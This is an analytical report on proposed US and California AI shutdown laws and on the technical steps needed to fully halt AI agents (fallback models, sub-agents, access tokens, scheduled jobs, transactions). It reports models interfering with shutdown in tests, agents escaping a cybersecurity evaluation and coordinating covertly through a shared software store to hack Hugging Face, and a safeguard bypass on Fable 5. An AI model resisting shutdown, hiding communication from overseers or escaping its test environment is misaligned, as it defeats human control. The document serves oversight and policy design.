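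### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
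- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill's examples of a loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

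Only the second kind requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the government could sometimes act before harm occurs. The definition of a loss of control is so broad that it could include trivial events. For example, a coding agent that deletes a rule from its settings file to finish a task faster has altered "operational rules" without authorization, even if the only result is messy code. The secretary could then issue an order, limited mainly by the requirement that any action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

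The same definition can also miss serious dangers. A model that gives expert help with a weapon to anyone who asks is doing what its users want, and there may be no covered incident until someone uses the weapon.

### From the order to court review

An emergency order would follow these steps:

1. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may include any of the four basic measures.
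2. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, the records of how the system has been running. It also notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms to the secretary that it has carried out the order.
3. CISA checks compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
4. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
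5. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

The duty to preserve the weights would allow the company to restore the model if the order proves mistaken, and investigators to study the version that misbehaved. The duty to notify users would help customers who depend on the model, although the notice might arrive after service has stopped.

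The bill is unusually thorough in requiring both confirmation and inspection. India's telecommunications rules require neither, and the June letter to Anthropic set up no public process for checking compliance. However, the bill's inspection duty begins only after the company confirms that it obeyed. If a company never confirmed, CISA would have to rely on its general power to investigate and demand documents.

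The first review could take a week, since a company might use all 48 hours before petitioning and the secretary could take five more days to answer. The company could go to court without waiting for that answer. It would have 60 days to file, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violating the law and $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million after 25 days, which equals the minimum annual revenue at which the law applies. The department could also refer a suspected violation to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

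A clause about minor violations could undermine these penalties. Under it, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a broken log. But the clause covers the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company could argue that it owed no penalty when its off switch failed and the model kept running for three weeks. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the clause.

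The bill also sets no deadline for stopping the model, although the secretary could put one in the order. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving records, notifying users and confirming compliance. In June, one user still had access to Fable 5 more than four and a half hours after Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. A deadline would make it much easier to tell a slow shutdown from a refusal.

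The bill sets no maximum duration for the order and no procedure for lifting it. If a company needed three weeks to repair its model, the 48-hour period for a petition would be over, and the bill would not entitle the company to a new decision. The secretary would have to report the incident and the order to Congress, but would have no deadline and no duty to publish anything. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public records laws. Other developers might therefore never learn what had gone wrong or how the company fixed it.

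### Applying the bill to the June and July incidents

The text of Lieu and Moran's bill does not support the broad claim they made for it. They said the bill would address the problems behind both the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face breach. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also mentions future cases in which a deployed model "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails".

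In June, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The secretary would probably have had no power to act under the bill, because weak guardrails are not a covered incident. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and there is no public evidence that the technique caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The government could have argued that Fable 5 pursued a goal Anthropic did not intend when it wrote code to exploit a flaw. But the model was following the researchers' requests, and their probing of its safeguards looks like the red-teaming that the bill excludes.

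The July breach is a closer case. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and its systems were not a controlled environment. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, so the attack happened outside it.

OpenAI could challenge an order over the breach on several grounds. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments, and the models were still working on the evaluation's task. OpenAI could add that it had wanted the models to find advanced attacks, so they were pursuing the intended goal even though they attacked the wrong target. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and that OpenAI had not released one of the two models.

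Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. In August, after those reports, Lieu told CNBC that unauthorized hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the bill that year. To cover these cases, Congress could make the exclusion stop applying as soon as a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. It would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

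### Acting on a forecast of harm

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident had occurred. The power extends to a company's development and internal use of a model, so it could apply to the unreleased OpenAI model.

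The secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. The summary lists fines of up to $10 million a day per violation of an emergency order, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, but also prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations.

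This design includes a written finding and an end date, both of which the Fable 5 order lacked. Its weakness is that judging a catastrophic risk requires a prediction, and experts may disagree about that prediction as sharply as they disagreed about Amazon's report. Officials would have to set out their reasoning in the written finding, but that reasoning could still be wrong.

Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On November 19, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The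 bill would include emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A license would give the regulator the kind of leverage California had over Cruise. It would be less useful against a model that escapes during testing, before its developer applies for approval.

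### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, after Politico reported on it. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order to suspend a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the department would need to show an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

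The numbers resemble those that *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on advanced AI, uses to define a "catastrophic risk". That law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", while Anthropic's draft requires an imminent threat, which is much harder to prove. For example, a company can foresee that criminals might misuse its model next year without knowing of anyone who is about to do so.

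Anthropic's draft sets a damage threshold ten times higher than the AI Kill Switch Act's but does not require the damage to have happened. This difference matters most for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The draft would allow a judge to act before an attack if the government showed that one was imminent. If the model had only followed a user's instructions, the AI Kill Switch Act might not allow an order until people had died.

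Independent evaluators on a Commerce Department registry could examine AI companies. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to inform the department, which would then have to prepare its case and persuade a judge. That could be too slow for a cyberattack in progress.

The draft would also prohibit every other department, agency or official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would rule out the Homeland Security power in the AI Kill Switch Act. It would probably also prevent a repeat of the June order, although the government could argue that an export restriction is not a suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that outcome, having lost two products to an order that gave no detailed reasons. That interest is a good reason to examine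 the draft's high thresholds skeptically, but not a reason to reject court approval.

### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that contained a "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he revived the idea in September 2026 amid alarm over AI systems attacking other companies. The preamble to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that defeated security protocols, sometimes working together, and apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons.

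The state's Government Operations Agency then prepared recommendations with its emergency services office and four outside experts: the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the political scientist Rob Reich, and former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman. Newsom published the recommendations on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not mention a requirement for a judge's prior approval.

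The power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. This would give the company a chance to choose a narrower remedy than the government might impose. Companies and officials could also dispute what counts as a refusal. In June, an Anthropic source said that officials had given the company 90 minutes to take down two models without explaining the threat. A company that asks for evidence before stopping its model has not clearly refused, so a California law should set a deadline for the company to respond.

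Two of the other recommendations would make an order easier to carry out. Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain that ability but not to test it, although CISA could add a testing requirement. California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, which is too long when the government may first learn from the report that it needs to issue an emergency order.

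California has not defined an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the SAFE AI Act also leaves "serious and immediate danger" undefined, so officials would have to work out under pressure what such words mean. Officials will always need some judgment, because nobody can list every way an AI system might become dangerous, but a law could give examples and specify what evidence an official must put in writing.

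### Whether a judge should approve an order first

American safety law already uses both approaches. The government needs a court order to close a dangerous workplace, but the FAA can ground an aircraft model immediately and defend the decision later.

Speed is the main argument for letting an official act first. The Future of Life Institute, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, said in the sponsors' announcement that advanced models could soon run cyberattacks "at machine speed". A judge who took two days to read the evidence might rule after the attack was over. Wrongly shutting down a hosted model also does less lasting harm than failing to prevent deaths from a biological weapon, because the company can restore the model from its preserved weights.

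Losing service still does harm, especially to hospitals and companies that have built a model into their work. At a court hearing, a judge can test the government's evidence before anyone loses service. In June, a judge could have asked officials why they were singling out Fable 5, and whether less capable models could find the same flaws. Judges can also protect a company from retaliation, which some critics suspected in that case.

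Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, gave a broader warning in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fears about AI could "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before an actual emergency occurs. This applies most directly to the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which rely on a forecast. The AI Kill Switch Act at least requires an incident, but it defines loss of control so loosely that the problem remains largely unsolved.

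India's experience supports Frazier's concern, because governments there have used a power meant for emergencies and public safety to prevent cheating in exams. An official who has used an emergency power once without serious consequences may find it easier to use again. Shutting down a major AI model would attract far more attention than a local internet outage, and that attention should discourage casual use, but a minor restriction on one company might not attract it.

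Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favored requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters support making companies build an off switch, but it offers little evidence about whether they want an official to be able to use it without a judge's approval.

Courts can act quickly on limited evidence. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. Congress could also let an official stop a model within hours, but require a judge to review the evidence and approve any shutdown longer than a few days.

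The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders have some of these features, but their 45-day limit is too long. It is more than twice the length of the 19-day Fable 5 outage. A limit of about a week would be better, because the government would have to assemble its evidence while the model was offline, and a company facing a mistaken order could expect it to end soon.

### Where the proposals stand

The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

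| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What the government would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; revision outlined on November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
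| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent threat to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Circulated to lawmakers as a draft |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency, after the company refuses to act | No bill yet |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in its "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of a new Congress in January. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. If it does not pass in time, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, when his party takes control of the chamber.

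Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law has been one of the main obstacles to a compromise. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would preserve state laws that offer more protection, but she had not released its text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, an approach that Democrats have resisted, according to The News International.

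California lawmakers can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", Lost Coast Outpost reported. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. A company could therefore face shutdown orders from both California and the federal government, and might have to keep its model offline until both governments lifted their orders.

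## What has to stop when an AI agent is halted

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to shut down its model, but an AI agent that uses the model may not stop when the model does. An agent in the middle of a task also relies on other companies' programs, accounts and services, and some of these can keep acting after the model stops answering.

In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The main agent reads the stock records, decides what the hotels need, and gives parts of this task to two sub-agents. An outside firm runs the price sub-agent, which collects quotes. The hotel chain runs the ordering sub-agent, which places orders with suppliers and pays for them. A scheduled job starts the process again every night.

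The table lists what can still act after someone orders a stop. The times are rough because they depend on how each company built its systems.

| Part | Who controls it | How to stop it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model's provider or a cloud company | Refuse new requests and cut off answers in progress | Seconds on one server, but longer across many regions and clouds |
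| The program that runs the agent | The hotel chain or its cloud host | End the program and block restarts | Seconds, if staff know where it is running |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | The hotel chain or a scheduling service | Freeze the queue and the schedule | Minutes |
| Sub-agents | The hotel chain and the outside firm | Stop each one's program and cut off its access | As long as the slowest company takes |
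| Access tokens at other companies | The company that issued the token and the service that accepts it | Revoke the token or wait for it to expire | Minutes to revoke; often an hour to expire |
| Transactions already begun | The supplier, payment service or bank | Finish, cancel or reverse them | Seconds to days |

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Halting it at any one of these places leaves something running or unfinished. Even cutting the power would not recall orders that suppliers had already received, and it might destroy the logs of those orders.

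### The model, the program and the fallback

An agent's program works in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task and a record of the work so far. The model returns a request for an action, such as ordering 400 towels. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

If the provider stops inference, the program gets no new requests. It may still be carrying out the last one, and if the model has already produced a list of orders, the program can work through the list without further help. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. The hotel chain or its cloud host can end the program directly. They also have to turn off automatic restarts, because cloud services commonly restart a program that has stopped unexpectedly.

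Stopping one model may not interrupt the agent's loop. Many agents have a fallback model, and when the usual model returns an error, the program sends the same record to the next model on its list. That record includes the goal, the earlier results and any malicious instructions an attacker has hidden in them. The replacement might refuse to continue, but switching models does not make that more likely.

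Fallback models are a sensible protection against outages, but they keep an agent running equally well through a halt order. After the June order took Fable 5 offline, Tech Jacks Solutions' *The 90-Minute Resilience Test* (2026) advised businesses to make models interchangeable, so that staff could replace one by changing a setting. Cosmic's automatic fallback, according to Spiro, picks the best available model from the same company.

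A fallback model can also come from a different company. Nine of the 30 widely used agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) let users choose among models from different providers. That choice makes an automatic fallback easy to add, though it is not one itself. An order to Anthropic would not stop an agent that could continue on a Google model, or on an open-weight model running in the hotel chain's own offices.

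A halted model and a broken one both return errors, so the program may not be able to distinguish them. One solution is a stop flag, a setting that the program must check before every model call and every tool call. When the flag is on, the program sends nothing to any model. The flag must be stored where the agent cannot change it, because an agent with access to its own settings could turn the flag off, even by accident while trying to fix an error.

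### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Each sub-agent may have its own program, credentials and fallback. Ending the main agent's program stops it from assigning new work, but the sub-agents can still finish the work they already have. In the hotel example, the chain can itself shut down the ordering sub-agent, but it has to ask the outside firm to stop the price sub-agent.

The hotel chain also needs to know which sub-agents exist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "recursive delegation" for when an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent, which can then do the same. The outside firm's sub-agent might have delegated work to a third company's agent without the hotel chain knowing. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a project at the US standards institute NIST identified the lack of a standard format for recording these chains as an obstacle to business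 use. Without such a record, someone ordering a stop may have to contact each company to find the next one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts between companies under which withdrawing an agent's authority would automatically invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The companies the agents deal with would then refuse those credentials, so the halt would not depend on the agents stopping themselves. However, each of those companies would have to join the scheme, and it could refuse a credential only after learning that the credential was no longer valid.

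Automatically spreading a halt to sub-agents is harder when several agents share one. Suppose the hotel chain's maintenance agent also uses the ordering sub-agent, to buy light bulbs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is still valid. If the hotel chain halted the purchasing agent under this system, the ordering sub-agent would keep working for the maintenance agent. That is the right result if the purchasing agent caused the problem. If the ordering sub-agent caused it, the hotel chain would have to cut off the sub-agent itself, even if other agents were using it.

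Agents can also coordinate without any formal delegation. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared store of software components as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Perez treats this channel as another place to intervene, one that no existing law covers. Stopping the agents one by one would have left their messages in the store, where any agent still running could have read them.

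Although queued and scheduled jobs are easier to find, they are also easier to forget. A queue holds tasks until a program is free to do them, and a scheduler starts programs at set times. Both usually run separately from the agent, so stopping the agent doesn't stop them. A scheduled job may fail harmlessly if its model is unavailable. Spiro says one of Cosmic's scheduled agents would log the failure and skip that run. But if the job has a fallback model and working credentials, it can restart the halted task while nobody is watching.

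Freezing a job queue is usually better than deleting it, because a freeze keeps the jobs from starting but preserves the list. Staff can then see what the agent had planned and later release the harmless jobs.

### How access tokens expire

An agent that works with other companies' systems needs permission to use accounts there. Many online services grant it through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without learning its password. In the hotel example, it would work like this:

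1. A manager logs in to the supplier's website and approves the ordering sub-agent.
2. The supplier's authorization server gives the sub-agent's program two strings of characters: an access token and a refresh token.
3. The program presents the access token with every order.
4. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one.

The access token works like a temporary pass, so anyone ordering a stop has to prevent the program from getting new ones and also deal with the one it already holds.

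*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to cancel its own tokens early. It requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If the supplier's server can revoke only refresh tokens, revocation will prevent renewals, but the current access token will keep working until it expires.

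How quickly cancelling a token takes effect depends on how the service checks it. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to look up what the token permits on the authorization server each time the program presents it, and a cancellation takes effect immediately. Other tokens contain all the information the service needs to decide. Checking these is faster, but because the service doesn't contact the server, it can keep accepting a token that the server has cancelled. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested either extra communication between the server and the service, for which no standard then existed, or tokens with short lifetimes.

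Under the standard, a program can revoke only tokens that the server issued to it. A regulator therefore could not use this route directly, although the account's owner or the server's operator can withdraw access by other means. A revocation may also reach some of the supplier's servers later than others. The server sends the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one. A stop procedure that sent the wrong token could therefore record a success while the real token still worked.

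### Revoking access before a token expires

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues access tokens for email, file storage and other business software. These tokens last an hour by default, but Microsoft can cancel them early using a method called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its tokens, Entra notifies the software, which then rejects the account's tokens even if they have not expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

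Because these sessions no longer rely on expiry, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours, which makes software more stable. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. The risk is greatest when the notice fails to arrive, because the token could then stay valid for more than a day. Microsoft had also tried shortening lifetimes, but found that this made software less reliable without eliminating the risk.

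Access can be ended early in fewer cases for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, a program's access can end early only when it is using Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's business services, and only if its developer has opted in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that lets an administrator mark an app as compromised and, if its tokens support this, cut it off without waiting 60 or 90 minutes. If the hotel chain used the command on its agent, the agent could quickly lose access to the company's email but still order from a supplier.

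The notice has to travel between companies to reach the supplier. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets standards for online identity, approved final specifications for sending such notices. They fill the gap that Lodderstedt and colleagues had identified twelve years earlier, and companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted them. The specification for continuous access evaluation covers "robotic users" as well as people. But it works only between companies that have agreed to send and receive the notices, and a small towel supplier may not have done so.

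Some credentials, such as API keys, bypass these systems. An API key is a long password for software, and it often has no expiry date. Microsoft notes that Entra's access rules do not apply to an agent that uses one. The hotel chain would have to cancel each key on the supplier's website or ask the supplier to cancel it.

A credential vault would help with both keys and tokens. *AI Identity* describes a vault that stores the real credentials and gives the agent only references to them. The hotel chain can then cut off the agent by cancelling the references, without waiting for any supplier to act. This works only if the chain set up the vault before the emergency and kept every credential in it.

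### A worked example of the delays

The following numbers are invented. The hotel chain receives a halt order at minute 0 and takes five minutes to spread the stop through its systems. From minute 5, its programs can no longer call a model or obtain new access tokens. Just before then, the ordering sub-agent received a supplier's token that lasts 60 minutes. The latest time at which it could use that token is:

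time for the stop to spread + lifetime of the token = 5 + 60 = 65 minutes

Suppose the model had already prepared 20 orders worth €500 each, and the ordering program sends one every three minutes. If the program keeps running, it sends the next order at minute 8 and the last at minute 65, so the hotel chain would spend €10,000 in the hour after its model calls ended.

Revoking the token shortens the time the program can keep ordering. If the chain asks the supplier to revoke the token at minute 5 and the revocation takes 15 minutes to reach the supplier's ordering system, access ends at minute 20. In those 15 minutes, the program could send five more orders, worth €2,500. Ending the program at minute 5 would prevent all of them, so revocation is most useful when a copy of the program survives or staff cannot find where it is running.

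The nightly job can cause a much longer delay, because if it last ran just before the stop, it will start again almost a day later. Blocking today's token will not stop it if it has separate credentials, and neither will blocking one model if it has a fallback. A freeze that reaches the scheduler at minute 5 prevents the job from starting.

| What can still act | With token expiry alone | With revocation and a job freeze |
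|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Until minute 5 | Until minute 5 |
| Access to the supplier | Until minute 65 | Until minute 20 |
| The nightly job | May start up to a day later | Cannot start after minute 5 |

The token's lifetime greatly affects these results. A 10-minute token would expire by 15 minutes after the order, even if nobody revoked it. With a 28-hour token and a failed revocation, access could last until 28 hours and 5 minutes after the order. If the chain did not block renewals, the program could keep replacing its access token for as long as the refresh token worked.

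### Finishing or reversing transactions

Revoking an AI agent's access token prevents new orders, but it may leave an earlier one unfinished. Suppose a hotel chain's ordering program asks a payment service to send €500 to a supplier, and the halt cuts the connection before the reply arrives. The chain doesn't know whether it has paid. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice.

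Programmers reduce this danger by making operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a towel order to 400 is idempotent, but adding 400 towels to an order is not, because repeating the instruction adds 800. To make a payment idempotent, the program attaches a unique number to the request. If the payment service receives the same number again, it returns the original result instead of charging the customer again.

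This protects against double payment, but resending every unfinished request after a halt is still unsafe. If the original request never arrived, resending it would make the payment that the halt was meant to prevent. Staff should use the number to look up what happened and then decide whether the payment should go ahead.

If a transaction has gone through, the chain may be able to offset it with a compensating transaction, such as a refund, a cancellation or a return. A well-designed program records how to undo each step before taking it. If it has reserved a delivery van and then paid a supplier, it would undo the steps in reverse order, requesting a refund and then releasing the van. This rarely restores the original situation completely. The supplier may charge a fee or may already have cut fabric to size, and people who have read an email will still know what it said.

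Reversing a transaction also requires access to the account. If the hotel chain revokes the only token that works at the supplier, it can no longer cancel its orders there. It should therefore keep a separate credential that can view and cancel orders but not place them. A staff member or a simple program without a model could use it to cancel the agent's orders after the agent has lost access. Similarly, stock exchanges can cancel a member's unexecuted orders themselves.

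A controlled stop is safer than an immediate one when abandoning the work halfway would do more harm than the agent could do while winding down. An agent moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, for example, might have deleted the old records but not yet written the new ones. If the order concerns the model's licence rather than anything the agent has done, it is probably better to let the agent finish the current batch. The same applies to an agent halfway through paying a company's staff.

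An immediate stop is safer than a controlled one when someone has hijacked the agent, when it is attacking another system, or when nobody understands what it is doing. A controlled stop depends on the software identifying the situation correctly, which Cruise's car failed to do when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Knight Capital's losses grew because its staff left its trading system connected to the market while they looked for the fault.

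The choice can differ between parts of the agent. The hotel chain could immediately block new orders and payments, then allow ten minutes for a separate program to finish or cancel the transactions under way. After ten minutes it would cut off all access, even if some transactions were unfinished, so that the controlled stop could not be used as an excuse to keep operating.

Few agents seem ready to be halted. Perez cites a survey of agent security that found many deployed agents lack safeguards for transactions or a way to roll back their actions. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that an agent that loses its model in the middle of a task may stall or repeat itself instead of reporting a clear error. It recommends saving checkpoints, records of progress from which a task can resume. The company reports no measured cases from the June shutdown, but its advice is sound for any long task.

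### Copies the developer does not control

A halt order may also have to cover copies of the model on other companies' machines. A cloud company that offers the model can usually stop it when the developer asks, as Amazon did in June. If a business runs a licensed copy on its own computers, the developer may be able to withdraw the licence but have no technical way to switch off the copy.

A narrow California law shows how an order could reach licensed copies. As Perez explains, the state's AI Transparency Act requires some AI systems to be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a business modifies a licensed system so that it no longer can, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The business must then stop using the system, and state or local government lawyers can sue to enforce the rule, which has applied since August 2026. The rule depends on the provider learning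 of the modification and on the business obeying, and it doesn't affect anyone else's copy.

Even this kind of control does not work for open-weight models. For these, Maldonado would have the government intervene before publication, the last point at which a single decision can affect every copy.

Open-weight models also limit what an order against a hosted model can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. It also warns that users can remove their safeguards relatively easily. If that gap holds, a freely available model would match a leading model's abilities within a year, so taking the leading model offline would keep those abilities from the public for a year at most. The delay could still help if it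 gave software companies time to repair the flaws the model had found.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with this limit in its definition of a "full shutdown". According to Perez's summary of the bill, a developer would have had to be able to promptly stop the training of a covered model, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control, such as a version the developer had trained further for a particular customer.

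Limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled made it possible to fulfil. Without that limit, the rule would have amounted to a ban on releasing weights. But a developer could have completed a "full shutdown" while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill partly addressed this by extending the duty to operators of computing clusters, the large groups of machines that can train or run such models. This would have covered some outside hosts, but not a person running a smaller model at home.

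SB 1047 also required developers to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez notes that its definition of a shutdown did not cover the systems a deployed agent acts on. In the hotel example, the model's developer could have shut down everything the bill covered and still left the ordering program with a valid token and 20 orders to send.

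Perez cites researchers' proposals to put the control in the hardware instead, using processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorization. This could stop a downloaded model running on such a processor, even if no one knew who had copied it. It would not affect the many chips already in use, and disabling a processor would also stop everything else running on it. No law in force requires such processors.

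### Stop controls in today's agents

Most widely used agents have a stop control, but it is often crude. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Users of five of the 30 agents could not easily intervene between assigning a task and receiving the result.

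These figures describe public documents as of December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the controls worked, and only four companies sent substantive comments on the findings. Some of the agents may have undocumented controls, and newer versions may have better ones. But a working pause button might stop only the main agent, leaving its tokens valid and its scheduled jobs running, so 20 out of 30 probably overstates how many agents could be stopped completely.

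If an agent's owner fails to stop it, an outside company could block it, but the company would first have to recognize the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied had stable, published technical identifiers that a website could check. Six of the 30 identified themselves in the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser. A supplier asked to block the hotel chain's agent might be unable to tell it from an employee placing an order.

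Microsoft now offers more precise controls for agents registered with Entra. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable a single agent or block them all. An administrator can also disable a "blueprint", the template from which a company creates agents of the same kind. Microsoft says this "instantly blocks all its agent identities" and calls it a "rapid kill-switch".

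That description is optimistic. Entra checks its access rules when it issues or renews a token, so a token that an agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the receiving service supports early revocation. A company may also need several rules to stop all its agents, because Microsoft treats an agent's own identity separately from any user account it has. Older agents may have no agent identity. When some Microsoft products lose their agent identities, they may switch to ordinary software identities, which lack the special tracking and controls. This is the same problem as a fallback model, except that the agent changes its credentials instead of its model.

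Disabling is at least easy to undo, so it is a better response to a temporary order than deletion. Deleting a blueprint also deletes the agents created from it, and Microsoft allows only 30 days to reverse that.

A stop control must also verify who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys anyone who asks it to stop is easy to sabotage, so the control should require proof of identity and operate outside the agent's ordinary conversation.

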